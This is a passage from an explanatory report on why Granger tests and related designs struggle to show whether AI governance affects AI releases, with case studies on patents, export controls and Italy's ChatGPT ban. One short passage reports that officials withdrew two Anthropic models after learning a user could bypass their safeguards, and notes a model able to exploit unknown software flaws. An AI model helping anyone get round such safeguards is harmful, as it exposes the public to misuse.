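The number of candidate dates limits how small the p-value can be. If one event month is compared with 11 placebo months, even ranking first of the 12 gives a p-value of 1/12, or 8.3%, so no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level requires at least 20 candidate dates, including the event's own.

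Placebo windows should avoid other governance events, so a 60-month sample may contain few of them. If five evenly spaced events each affect six months, the remaining 30 months contain only five clean six-month windows. The smallest possible p-value for a single event is then 1/6. Testing all five events together lowers it to about 0.4%, because there are 252 ways to choose five windows out of ten. That test could show that the events had some effect as a group, but not which of them did.

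Overlapping windows would provide more dates but, as with rolling windows, not much more information. The ranking also assumes that the event could equally well have happened on any of the dates. Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, studied experiments in which researchers really do draw each unit's start date at random. When an effect is strong, the p-value shrinks roughly in proportion to

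1 / Kᴺ

where K is the number of possible start dates and N is the number of units. The number of possible dates therefore matters much more than the length of the series. With 12 possible dates, one state's law has a floor of 1/12, and two states with independent dates have a floor of 1/144. But governments don't draw dates at random, and states often copy each other's laws.

Placebo dates also don't solve the problem of changing trends. Chen notes that a trend that mimics the start of a policy is indistinguishable from an effect. In the earlier example, growth speeds up in April 2024 and no policy has any effect. If the analyst compares average growth before and after each of the 47 possible dates, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 tie for second place. Their p-value is 3/47, or about 6%, only because they came a month after growth sped up.

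### Modelling the events directly

Some of these problems come from forcing irregular events into monthly columns. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, instead models the rate at which events happen at each moment. For AI releases it could be

λ(t) = μ + Σ αᵣωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)) + Σ α₉ωe^(−ω(t − uⱼ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of releases per month at time t, and μ is the background rate. The first sum runs over past releases, at times tᵢ, and the second over past governance events, at times uⱼ. Each α is the number of extra releases that one event directly triggers, and ω sets how quickly an event's influence fades. If α₉ is 0.5 and ω is 1 per month, a governance event raises the release rate by 0.5 releases per month at first and by 0.18 releases per month after one month. Governance events Granger-cause releases in this model if α₉ is not zero.

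The model keeps the exact order of events. It lets a framework published on 3 March influence a release on 20 March, whereas a monthly Granger test would place both in the same period. But the standard version allows only positive values of α, because a negative value could make the release rate fall below zero. An analyst looking for a slowdown therefore needs a variant that permits negative influences and keeps the rate positive in some other way.

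A Hawkes process also can't make five events more informative. The event windows total 30 months and, at 3.9 releases a month, contain about 117 releases, with a standard deviation of about 11 if releases arrive at random. The smallest change a test could detect with 80% power is about 30 releases, or 26%, the same as in the monthly calculation.

### Patents and public attention

*Coupled-NeuralHP*, the study of AI patenting and public response, fits a Hawkes process to data from January 2014 to December 2023. The patents come from a dataset in which the US Patent and Trademark Office used machine learning to identify AI inventions and sort them into eight technologies, such as vision, speech and hardware. The measure of public response combines American Google searches for 20 terms, including "deepfake", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT". It measures attention and doesn't show whether people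 wanted more or less regulation.

The model treats patents as a Hawkes process with an added term for public response, which can raise or lower the patent rate. A function keeps the rate positive. Each month's public response depends on the previous month's response and patents. The researchers trained versions of the model on data up to 2021 and used 2022 to choose between them. They then refitted the chosen version with the 2022 data included and tested its forecasts on 2023. This is the kind of out-of-sample test that Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee recommended.

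The chosen model forecast patent counts with a typical error of 471, compared with 532 for a plain Hawkes process. But the test covers only 12 months, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −61 to 167. The improvement also doesn't come from linking patents to public response, because the typical error was still 471 with all links between the two switched off.

The link from public response to patents is the closer parallel to governance influencing AI development, but past public response did not improve forecasts of patenting, as Granger causality requires. Adding the link raised the typical error to 488 and made the model's fit to the 2023 counts clearly worse.

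This is weaker evidence against an influence than it seems. The US patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so if a company filed one in response to public interest in early 2022, it would not appear in the data until the second half of 2023. The model links patents to public response in the same month, which is much too short a delay to capture such a reaction. The method also performed poorly at finding this kind of link in simulated data that contained it, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 1 means finding every true link and no false ones. It scored 0.73 for links from patents to public response.

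The real data also provide little support for the opposite direction. Removing the model's link from patents to public response did not change the error in forecasting public response. The paper emphasises that every robustness check produced the same one-way pattern, with four of eight possible links active. However, the settings capped the number of active links at four and switched the reverse links off, so these results are not independent evidence of a stable structure.

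### The 2022 milestones

For the paper's placebo test, the researchers took the 12 months before and the 12 months after each month of 2022. They compared one model for the whole period with separate models for the two halves. A positive score meant that the separate models predicted better, as they should if something had changed.

Of the 12 months, only February, the top-ranked placebo month, and April, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, had positive scores. The only governance event, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, appears tenth in the paper's table, but its score of −1.66 should place it fifth. Three of the eight placebo months scored higher, so its p-value is 4/9, or 44%, if the other milestones are left out.

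The test could not have given a significant result for the Bill of Rights, even if its month had ranked first. The p-value would have been 8.3% among all 12 months, or 11% against the eight placebo months alone. The placebo months were also not independent comparisons, because windows for neighbouring months share 23 of their 24 months. The top three months were February, April and March, so February may have ranked first because of something that happened in April.

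Testing the four milestones together lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1 in 495, the probability that they would take the top four places by chance. With the table's order corrected, they ranked 2nd, 5th, 9th and 11th, for an average of 6.75. Four months picked at random would average 6.5.

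## Policies that react to progress, expected rules and other shocks

More events would give a Granger test more power, but even centuries of data wouldn't turn a forecast into a cause.

### Governance that reacts to capability

AI progress can cause governance as well as the other way round, and Executive Order 14409 is a clear example. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order, which had required AI companies to disclose details of their internal safety tests. A month later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In spring 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government test such models. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government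 gets up to 30 days of exclusive access, apparently to secure critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools.

Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that Mythos forced this reversal, because opponents of regulation had assumed that models would never become dangerous enough to need it. This is an opinion article, and nobody can observe a 2026 without Mythos. But the explanation fits the facts well, since the same administration changed its position within 16 months and its order covers only cyber capabilities, where Mythos had shown a danger.

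A Granger test already allows for the simplest kind of reaction. If governments respond only to models in the development series, then the past of that series predicts the response, and the governance event adds nothing to the forecast. The test goes wrong when governments know about a capability that isn't in the series yet. Shortly after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model that it had derived from Mythos 5. The causal diagram is

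Mythos → Executive Order 14409

Mythos → Fable 5

A data series built from public releases leaves out Mythos, so the president's order appears before the jump in capability. If governments regularly acted between a private breakthrough and its public release, their orders would help forecast jumps in public capability, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that regulation speeds up AI. Testing whether capability predicts orders wouldn't reveal the mistake, because public capability had not yet risen when the president signed.

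Policy soon affected development too, when an export directive led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Coleman reports that officials acted after Amazon told them how a user could bypass the safeguards. All of these events happened in June, so monthly data cannot separate them.

### Who leads attention to AI

The closest time-series evidence on what influences AI policymakers is about attention to AI rather than AI capability. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI. Schiff counted them by week from January 2017 to December 2019 and used keywords to find those about ethics, innovation or international competition.

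The study found that a one-standard-deviation rise in public messages was associated with 1.49 more messages from Congress in the same week, or 22% of Congress's weekly average (p = 0.003). A one-standard-deviation rise in messages from Congress was associated with 753 more public messages, or 2.4% of the public's average (p = 0.002). Schiff takes this difference as a sign that the public influences Congress much more than the reverse.

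The percentages are weak evidence of that, because a same-week comparison mainly measures how closely two series move together, which is the same in both directions. The two p-values are also almost identical. The percentage is larger for Congress at least partly because small counts fluctuate more. If messages arrived at random, a weekly count averaging 6.7 would typically vary by 39%, and one averaging 31,322 by less than 1%.

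Schiff's second analysis, a VAR with all three groups and two weekly lags, is more informative because it uses the order of events. A rise in public attention led to more messages from Congress and accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Congress had no such influence on the public. The public seemed to lead Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

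Schiff warns that neither analysis accounts for elections or focusing events, such as a scandal that draws attention to a problem. A scandal could prompt the public to post the same day and congressional staff to respond a week later, which would make the public seem to lead. Schiff argues that such outside influences are less likely where the relationship runs mostly one way, but a difference in reaction speed would also produce a one-way pattern. The study also measures messages rather than laws, and its data end almost three years before ChatGPT launched.

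### Rules that companies expect

Companies often know that a rule is coming and change their plans before it applies. The effect then appears in the data before its cause:

expected rule → change in releases now

expected rule → rule takes effect later

The textbook example of this problem is that share prices Granger-cause dividends. Suppose a company usually pays a dividend of 10 a year, and that each year investors learn some news, n, about the next dividend:

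Dₜ₊₁ = 10 + nₜ

If investors value the share at the sum of its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate r, its price is

Pₜ = 10/r + nₜ/(1 + r)

Rearranging the second equation to find n and substituting it into the first gives

Dₜ₊₁ = 10 + (1 + r)(Pₜ − 10/r)

This year's price therefore predicts next year's dividend perfectly. Past dividends don't help forecast the price, which moves only when there is fresh news. A Granger test would indicate that prices cause dividends and not the reverse, even though the price moved only because investors expected the dividend.

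In Marsh and Merton's model, the same data suggest that managers gradually adjust dividends towards the level that share prices imply. Campbell and Shiller showed that roughly the same coefficients would appear if dividends were simply persistent and prices noisy.

Suppose AI companies release four models a month and a new rule will apply from July. To avoid it, they move three releases from the third quarter to the second, so they release five models a month from April to June and three a month from July to September. Releases fall by 40% between the two quarters, but the six-month total is still 24, so the rule has not prevented any releases. If companies did this before every rule, a surge in releases would help to forecast the next rule, so releases would also seem to cause regulation.

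OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview in response to a government request, which would not appear in any list of laws and orders. If the analyst dates the policy to August, when the White House announced its review framework, the preview would look like anticipation. Coleman describes the period from June to August as an ad hoc review regime. By late July, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft of the framework, so they knew its likely terms before the public did.

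Ideally, an analyst would date an event to when companies learned of it, but outsiders often can't find out when that was. The analyst can still check for anticipation by adding future values of the events column to the regression. If July's rule is related to June's releases, the analyst can't simply assume that the rule came first and the releases responded to it. Companies may have prepared for the rule, or lawmakers may have reacted to the releases, and the regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

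### Shocks that affect both

A third factor can influence both governance and development. For ChatGPT, the diagram might be

launch of ChatGPT → new AI laws

launch of ChatGPT → investment → more models

If governments took one year to respond to an advance in AI and the investment it attracted took two years to produce new models, the laws would help to forecast the models. Chip supply and elections could have similar effects. A new generation of chips might raise capability and prompt tighter export controls, and a new president might change both AI rules and companies' willingness to invest.

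*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) gives an example of this problem in which a hidden variable drives two measurements of the heart and circulation. Changing one would not affect the other, but a Granger test may still show a link between them.

The standard remedy is a conditional Granger test, which includes the past of the common cause, Z, in both forecasts. X then Granger-causes Y only if

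σ²(Y | past Y, past Z) > σ²(Y | past Y, past Z, past X)

Sims's famous finding that money Granger-causes national income disappeared when he later added interest rates, according to lecture notes from the University of Houston. The test's major drawback, according to the same notes, is that its result depends on which other series are included, and an analyst can never be sure of having included enough of them.

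Each added series also makes it harder to detect a real effect. The table assumes 60 months of data and six lags of every series. The last column shows the share of the remaining squared error that past governance events would have to explain to be significant at the 5% level.

| Common causes included | Coefficients | Degrees of freedom | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 41 | 25% |
| Investment | 19 | 35 | 29% |
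| Investment and chip supply | 25 | 29 | 33% |
| Investment, chip supply and public attention | 31 | 23 | 40% |
| All of these and hiring | 37 | 17 | 49% |

An analyst could save observations by combining the four series into one index, which would need six coefficients instead of 24. Chen and Wang describe dynamic factor models, which summarise many series by a few shared components. The index works only if the four series move together, and it might leave out the part of chip supply that matters for policy.

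ChatGPT's launch and the 2024 election pose a different problem because each happened only once. In monthly data, a step variable for the election changes from 0 to 1 in November 2024, and one for the revocation of President Biden's order does so in January 2025. The two variables differ in only two months, so a regression could barely separate the effect of the revocation from the effects of everything else that changed with the government.

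### Series that make the answer worse

It might seem safest to include every series that the data have room for. But some of them can hide a real effect. If a law discourages investors and lower investment then delays new models, the diagram is

law → investment → releases

The law does affect releases here, so *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) treats this kind of indirect link as genuine Granger causality. Adding investment to the regression would remove the link, because the law doesn't improve the forecast further once investment is known. Investment is a confounder if ChatGPT drives it and a channel for the law's effect if the law drives it, and it may well be both.

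Other series can create a link from nothing. A company's share price, for example, might depend on new rules and on what investors have heard about its next model:

new rule → share price ← news of a coming model

If a strict rule comes out and the share price doesn't fall, investors have probably heard that a good model is coming. Among months with the same share price, rules will therefore help to forecast releases, even though the two are unrelated. Statisticians call the share price in this diagram a collider.

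*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo, 2025) proposes a method, causalised Granger causality, to deal with both kinds of false link. It accepts a link between two series only if the link appears both when the pair is tested alone and when all the other series are included. ChatGPT's effect on both laws and models would create a link in the first test but not in the second, which includes ChatGPT. Including the share price would create a link only in the second test, so the method would reject both links.

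In Adedayo's main simulations, with 30 series of 5,000 observations each, the method detected at least 94% of the true links and falsely detected less than 1% of the absent ones. On data from the developers of a rival method, it falsely detected 54% of the absent links. A study of AI policy using monthly data would need more than 400 years to collect 5,000 observations.

The method also assumes there are no hidden variables, which is a more serious limitation. An unmeasured common cause, such as Mythos in April 2026, can produce a link in both tests. Adedayo's claim that the combination "reveals only true causal links" therefore holds at best when the data include every relevant variable, which is doubtful for AI policy.

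### Policies that hide their own effect

A policy can also work even when it doesn't help to forecast the outcome. A heating system with a good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days and keeps the house at 20 degrees. The indoor temperature never changes, so past fuel use can't help to forecast it, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the heating has no effect.

Company safeguards could have the same effect on AI incidents. The diagram has two paths that cancel:

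more capable models → more incidents

more capable models → stronger safeguards → fewer incidents

Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, showed that the problem goes beyond perfect thermostats. In an invented AI version of his model, incidents and safeguards are both measured relative to their normal levels:

incidentsₜ = 0.8 incidentsₜ₋₁ − 0.5 safeguardsₜ + uₜ

safeguardsₜ = 1.6 incidentsₜ₋₁ + eₜ

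Each unit of safeguards prevents half an incident. Companies strengthen them after a bad month, with some random variation, e. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

incidentsₜ = uₜ − 0.5eₜ

The safeguards have completely removed the tendency for one bad month to follow another. Past safeguards don't appear in this equation, so they don't Granger-cause incidents, although past incidents Granger-cause safeguards. If companies responded only half as strongly, last month's incidents would help predict this month's, but past safeguards would still add nothing to the forecast.

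Granger dismissed Buiter's framework as "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic" because real governments control their instruments imperfectly, have different information from the public and don't know exactly how the economy works. Buiter added all three complications to the model in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986) and got the same result.

Buiter's claim that the result also holds whatever the delay before a policy takes effect is too strong if policy has a random element. Suppose safeguards reduce incidents a month later. Last month's random variation in safeguards then affects this month's incidents but can't be inferred from past incidents, so data on past safeguards would improve the forecast. With a delay, a Granger test misses the effect only if companies set their safeguards by an exact rule that the analyst can reconstruct from past incidents.

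Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument and the (Mis)Use of Causality Tests*, show that Granger tests can mislead policymakers. They simulated an economy with several measures of money, including a Divisia index, which weights cash and deposits by the value of the services they provide. Keeping the growth of this index constant stabilised inflation better than the alternatives, including a standard interest rate rule. Yet the index was the only instrument that failed to Granger-cause prices, so a central bank that chose its instrument by Granger tests would have rejected it.

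When a test finds no effect from AI laws, a thermostat effect is an unlikely explanation, because no government adjusts its laws month by month to keep releases or capability steady. Low statistical power is a better explanation. A thermostat effect is more plausible for safeguards inside companies, which several developers strengthened in 2025 when they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. If the number of incidents stayed flat, the safeguards could have been useless or could have worked very well.

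### When a Granger result can show an effect

*Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler, 2012) defines X as a cause of Y if intervening to change X now would change Y later. Forecasts alone can't establish this because, as *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) explains, different causal systems can generate data with exactly the same probabilities. Ruling out the alternatives requires a further assumption.

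White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, identified an assumption that is enough. They call it conditional exogeneity. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, write it for a system with two lags as

(Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂) ⊥ εₜ | Wₜ

Here X contains the policy and the outcome, ε contains all unobserved influences on their current values, and W is a set of control variables. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". For AI policy, past governance events and past releases must be unrelated to the unobserved influences on current releases, after controlling for W.

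If that condition holds, past policy Granger-causes the outcome if and only if it has a real effect. A significant result therefore means that either the policy has a real effect or the controls are inadequate, and the p-value can't show which.

Good controls are proxies for the hidden influences. White and Pettenuzzo allow the analyst to include later values of these controls, which is useful when information about research comes out late. For example, a company's training losses could help account for private breakthroughs in earlier months. But past policy must not affect the controls. A rule that slowed research would also change the training losses, so the best available proxies for the pace of research may violate this condition exactly when policy works.

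White and Pettenuzzo also assume that current policy doesn't affect the outcome within the same period. Their result is therefore compatible with Buiter's, in which safeguards act immediately. They further assume that companies keep behaving the same way when the government changes how it makes policy. If the White House promised to restrict every model that could find software flaws, companies might hide or delay such models, and a relationship from earlier years would no longer predict their behavior.

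### Records of why governments acted

Defenders of time-series methods can answer much of this criticism by using historical records, which can show which policy changes were reactions to the outcome. The economists Christina and David Romer read the Federal Reserve's records to find occasions when it deliberately slowed the economy to reduce inflation. They later sorted American tax changes by the motives that politicians gave at the time. A tax rise meant to reduce an old deficit is much less of a reaction to the economy than a tax cut meant to end a recession.

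Joshua Angrist and Guido Kuersteiner developed a more formal version. They estimate how likely each decision was, given what policymakers knew, and test whether the unpredictable part of the decisions is related to later outcomes. In the safeguards example, this means studying e, the random variation, instead of the response to incidents.

Public records are enough for such a study to sort some AI policy events, because laws and orders state their purposes, and legislatures and parties publish their plans. The reasons for individual decisions are often harder to find. Coleman notes that the federal review process is classified, and much of what is known about the talks between Anthropic and the White House comes from news reports.

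| Event | Main reason | What set the date | Problem for a causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | A pledge in the 2024 party platform | The inauguration | Companies had six months' notice, and the government changed too |
| First possible EU fines for general-purpose models | The AI Act | A timetable in the 2024 law | Companies had two years' notice |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos | Talks within the White House | A reaction to capability |
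| Export directive on two Anthropic models | A report that users could bypass safeguards | The report | A reaction to a specific model |

The revocation and the EU fines are the better candidates for these tests, because AI progress in January 2025 or August 2026 didn't determine their dates. But companies can easily anticipate fixed dates. The executive order and the export directive gave companies less time to prepare, but officials issued them because of what the models could do. Few AI policy events so far have been both unexpected and unrelated to recent progress.

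The timing of Executive Order 14409 comes closest to being independent of AI progress. The order itself was a reaction to Mythos, but nothing suggests that AI capability explains the 12 days between the draft that Trump rejected and the version he signed, so an analyst could treat the exact date as partly accidental. Daily data could in principle show whether releases responded to the delay, but the two versions also differed in content, and very few frontier models come out in 12 days.

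Sorting events by motive also leaves fewer of them to study. Of the four events in the table, only the revocation has a date unrelated to AI progress and a full six months of data after it. By the earlier calculation, a test could reliably detect the effect of a single event only if it changed the number of releases by at least about 58% for half a year.

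## Comparing places and developers the policy did not reach

A new generation of chips speeds up AI development in countries with and without a new AI law. Researchers can therefore use the countries without the law to estimate what would have happened anyway. Neither a Granger test nor its simplest alternative includes this comparison.

### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series analysis fits a trend to data from before a policy, extends it, and measures how far the later data depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini demonstrate the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. From 59 months of hospital data, they estimate that admissions for heart attacks and similar events fell by about 11%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%.

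The equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ + error

where X is the policy's step coding and T₀ is the month it starts. β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in slope. The original article had t in place of (t − T₀), which Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020), in their *Corrigendum*, put right. The difference is large. If a policy in month 36 raises growth by one point a month and causes no jump, the original equation gives β₂ = −36, which looks like a disastrous first month.

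This design removes steady growth, but not other events at about the same time. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. In AI, the faster growth that began around April 2024 would count as an effect of the Seoul commitments in May. Abadie (2021) says in *Using Synthetic Controls* that single-series methods work well for large short-term effects but less well for longer-term ones, because other shocks have more time to interfere.

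### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences, the method behind the estimates for Georgia's scholarship, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose developers in a country with a new licensing rule released 20 models in the quarter before the rule and 17 in the quarter after. In a neighbouring country without the rule, developers released 16 and then 18. The estimate is

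(17 − 20) − (18 − 16) = −5

A simple before-and-after comparison would give −3, because it ignores the growth that the first country would have had without the rule.

The method removes permanent differences between the countries, such as their size, and any shock that adds the same number of releases in both. It can't remove a shock to only one of them. If a large developer in the first country went bankrupt in the same quarter, the estimated effect of the rule would include the releases lost to the bankruptcy.

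*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most popular design of its kind. Its main assumption, parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) lists two further conditions: the policy must have no effect before it starts and must not affect the comparison group.

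Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have low power, so a difference in trends that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to distort the result. The estimate also depends on whether researchers assume that releases in both countries would have grown by the same number or the same percentage. With equal percentage growth, the first country would have reached 22.5 releases without the policy, and the effect would be −5.5.

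### Building a comparison from several countries

Often no single country is a good match. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several countries, chosen to resemble the treated one before the policy:

effectₜ = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + …)

Country 1 has the policy. The weights w can't be negative and must add up to one. To study how reunification affected West Germany's income per person, Abadie and two co-authors combined Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). Readers can judge whether this combination is a sensible stand-in for West Germany. Researchers can also publish the weights before they see any results, which makes p-hacking harder.

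| Design | Comparison | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The series' own earlier trend | Steady growth | Anything else that changed at the time |
| Difference-in-differences | Another group | Shocks that move both groups equally | Shocks that affect one group more |
| Synthetic control | A weighted average of several groups | Shared shocks, even if some groups react more strongly, provided that the average matches the treated group well | Shocks to the treated group alone |

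### Forks after American export controls

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues use difference-in-differences to ask whether American restrictions led Chinese developers to engage more with open models, which anyone can download and adapt. They measure engagement by the weekly number of forks on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. A fork is a developer's own copy of a project, or repository.

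They pool four policy events and compare the weeks around each one with the week just before it. Repositories related to large language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week in the China-associated series and 0.012 in the US-associated series, a difference of 0.131. They also subtract the corresponding difference for other repositories, which should remove the effect of anything that raised Chinese activity on GitHub in general. They found the largest gap around export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

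The researchers assign forks to countries by the hour of the day, so the labels "China" and "US" are less reliable than they sound. Forks made up to and including hour 17 count as China-associated, and later ones count as US-associated. Assuming the hours are in UTC, as GitHub's timestamps are, the Chinese series covers 8 am to 2 am in Beijing, but also the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The American series covers only six hours, from 2 pm to 8 pm in New York in summer.

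If forks rose by the same number in every hour of the day, the 18-hour series would gain three times as much as the six-hour one. The actual ratio is about 12, so window length doesn't explain the whole gap. But the extra forks could have come from Bangalore or Berlin as easily as from Beijing.

New models are another possible explanation, since they give developers something to fork. Three well-known launches came within two months of the policy events:

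| Policy event | Date | Launch | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS and Science Act | 9 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 13 |
| First controls on advanced chips | 7 October 2022 | ChatGPT | 54 |
| Expanded chip controls | 17 October 2023 | None of the three | |
| Further revision of the controls | 2 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 |

If the study's window is five weeks on each side of an event, it includes Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek-V3 but not ChatGPT. It also excludes DeepSeek's R1 model, which drew far more attention than V3 but came out 49 days after the December controls. A launch that attracted both groups equally would cancel out, but DeepSeek is a Chinese company and may well have attracted more Chinese developers. DeepSeek can't have trained V3 in the 24 days between the controls and its release, so forks of that model were not a response to the controls. Subtracting activity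 in other repositories doesn't remove the effect of a launch, because a new language model mainly affects repositories related to language models.

The baseline is also fragile because it is a single week. China's National Day holiday lasts from 1 to 7 October. If the weeks count back from the event, the baseline for the October 2022 controls runs from 30 September to 6 October, when many Chinese developers were on holiday. Their return to work could then look like a reaction to the controls. The comparison with other repositories would remove this holiday effect only if the holiday reduced both kinds of forks by the same number.

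The CHIPS and Science Act is an odd member of the group because it mainly subsidises American chipmaking. The five weeks after it also overlap with the five weeks before the October controls, so some days in September count as both after the Act and before the controls.

Jin and colleagues also report a shift in Chinese research towards efficiency methods, such as compressing models to run on less hardware. They count Chinese contributions to papers on these topics, subtract American ones, and compare the gap with its size in the third quarter of 2022. This gap would widen if Chinese researchers published more papers on every topic, so the share of each country's own papers that concern efficiency would better measure emphasis. The data start in 2022, so only two quarters before the baseline can show whether the gap was already widening.

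The study is fairly good evidence that interest in open models grew faster outside American afternoon hours around these dates, but much weaker evidence that export controls were the reason. Forks measure how many people copy a project, so even strong evidence that the controls caused the faster growth wouldn't show whether they slowed China's frontier models.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. The ban suits difference-in-differences unusually well, although studies of it measure how access to AI affects programmers rather than how governance affects AI development.

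Italy's ban on ChatGPT was sudden, so Italians had little time to prepare. It applied to all of them at once. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who choose when to adopt a tool may differ in skill or motivation. Similar neighbouring countries kept their access. Programmers' output can respond within days, and GitHub records it by the minute. The regulator acted over privacy, not because of anything Italian programmers were producing. Because the ban ended, researchers could check whether its effect ended too.

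Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They found that the probability of an Italian developer publishing a software release on a given day fell by about 50% for the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They suggest that developers lost time finding ways around the ban. Google search data support this. On the first working day, Italy's search index for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, was 52 percentage points higher than in a synthetic control built from other EU countries.

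The 50% figure is weakly supported. It applies only to users who listed an organisation, for whom the daily probability fell from about 2.4% to 1.2%. The paper tested four outcomes in two groups of users over those two days. Of the eight results, this was the only significant one, and it would not pass a Bonferroni correction.

The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaces the earlier paper and reaches a different conclusion. It covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain as a comparison, and uses four weekdays on each side of the ban. It finds no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code, but the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may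 have been slowing these developers down. Placebo bans on the previous weekend and before Easter 2022 did not produce the same pattern.

Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new repositories, code changes and proposed changes. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2%.

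They attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window, which could miss effects that take time to build up. Their own weekly estimates don't support that explanation, because the largest fall, 8%, came in the first week, when the two studies cover nearly the same days. A difference in measurement may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether a developer did anything that day, so a drop from ten changes to five would not show up. However, they report broadly similar findings when they count actions instead.

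The weekly estimates also suggest that 6.4% is too high. Averaging them over four-week periods gives

| Period | Italian output relative to comparison countries (last week before the ban = 1) |
|---|---|
| Five to eight weeks before the ban | 1.04 |
| One to four weeks before | 0.99 |
| During the ban | 0.95 |
| Four weeks after | 1.01 |

Italy's output was already falling behind before the ban. During the ban, it was only 4% lower than in the preceding four weeks, a difference that would probably not be statistically significant. The study still passed the usual check for parallel trends because no individual week before the ban differed significantly from the baseline. Roth and colleagues describe this weakness in the check, which can miss an existing trend.

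Both teams calculate standard errors as if users were independent. But only one country, Italy, had a ban, and a strike or local holiday there would affect thousands of users at once. Their confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow, a problem Conley and Taber also found in estimates of the effect of Georgia's scholarship.

Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, studies the ban without a comparison country. The data are daily counts from a volunteer project that tests networks for censorship. Kikuchi fits a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the average count switches between several unobserved states, and links a low period to the ban. But the counts could also have fallen because volunteers ran fewer tests, and a similar fall in France would have revealed that. The paper also misdates the ban as 27 March to 11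 April, starting it four days early and ending it 17 days early. Those are the first and last days of Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 sample, which may explain the error.

### Which frontier developers could serve as a comparison?

A ban in Italy can affect Italian programmers' output without affecting French programmers' output. A model's release date can also differ by country, which is why GovAI could compare European releases with American ones. Development is harder to separate by country because a company usually trains a model once and offers it in many countries.

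*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. It also predicts a "Brussels effect", in which European rules shape policy elsewhere. American developers are therefore a poor comparison group for European ones. Suppose the Act leads European developers to release three fewer models and American developers two fewer. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of −1, although the Act prevented five releases.

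Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If a rule makes one developer move from Europe to America and release its model there, Europe loses a release and America gains one. Comparing the two regions gives an estimated effect of −2 releases, even though the worldwide total does not change. Abadie recommends leaving out units that the policy may have affected indirectly, which is easier with 40 American states than with a few frontier developers.

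Companies published their safety frameworks at different times, so an analyst could compare early adopters with later ones. But a standard regression on such data also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, which Roth and colleagues call a "forbidden" comparison. Suppose a company that adopted a framework in 2023 goes from ten releases in 2024 to eight in 2025 as its rules become stricter. Another company adopts one in 2025 and goes from ten releases to nine. The comparison gives

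(9 − 10) − (8 − 10) = +1

The second framework seems to have added a release, even if both frameworks reduced the number of releases. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing adopters only with companies that have not yet adopted a framework.

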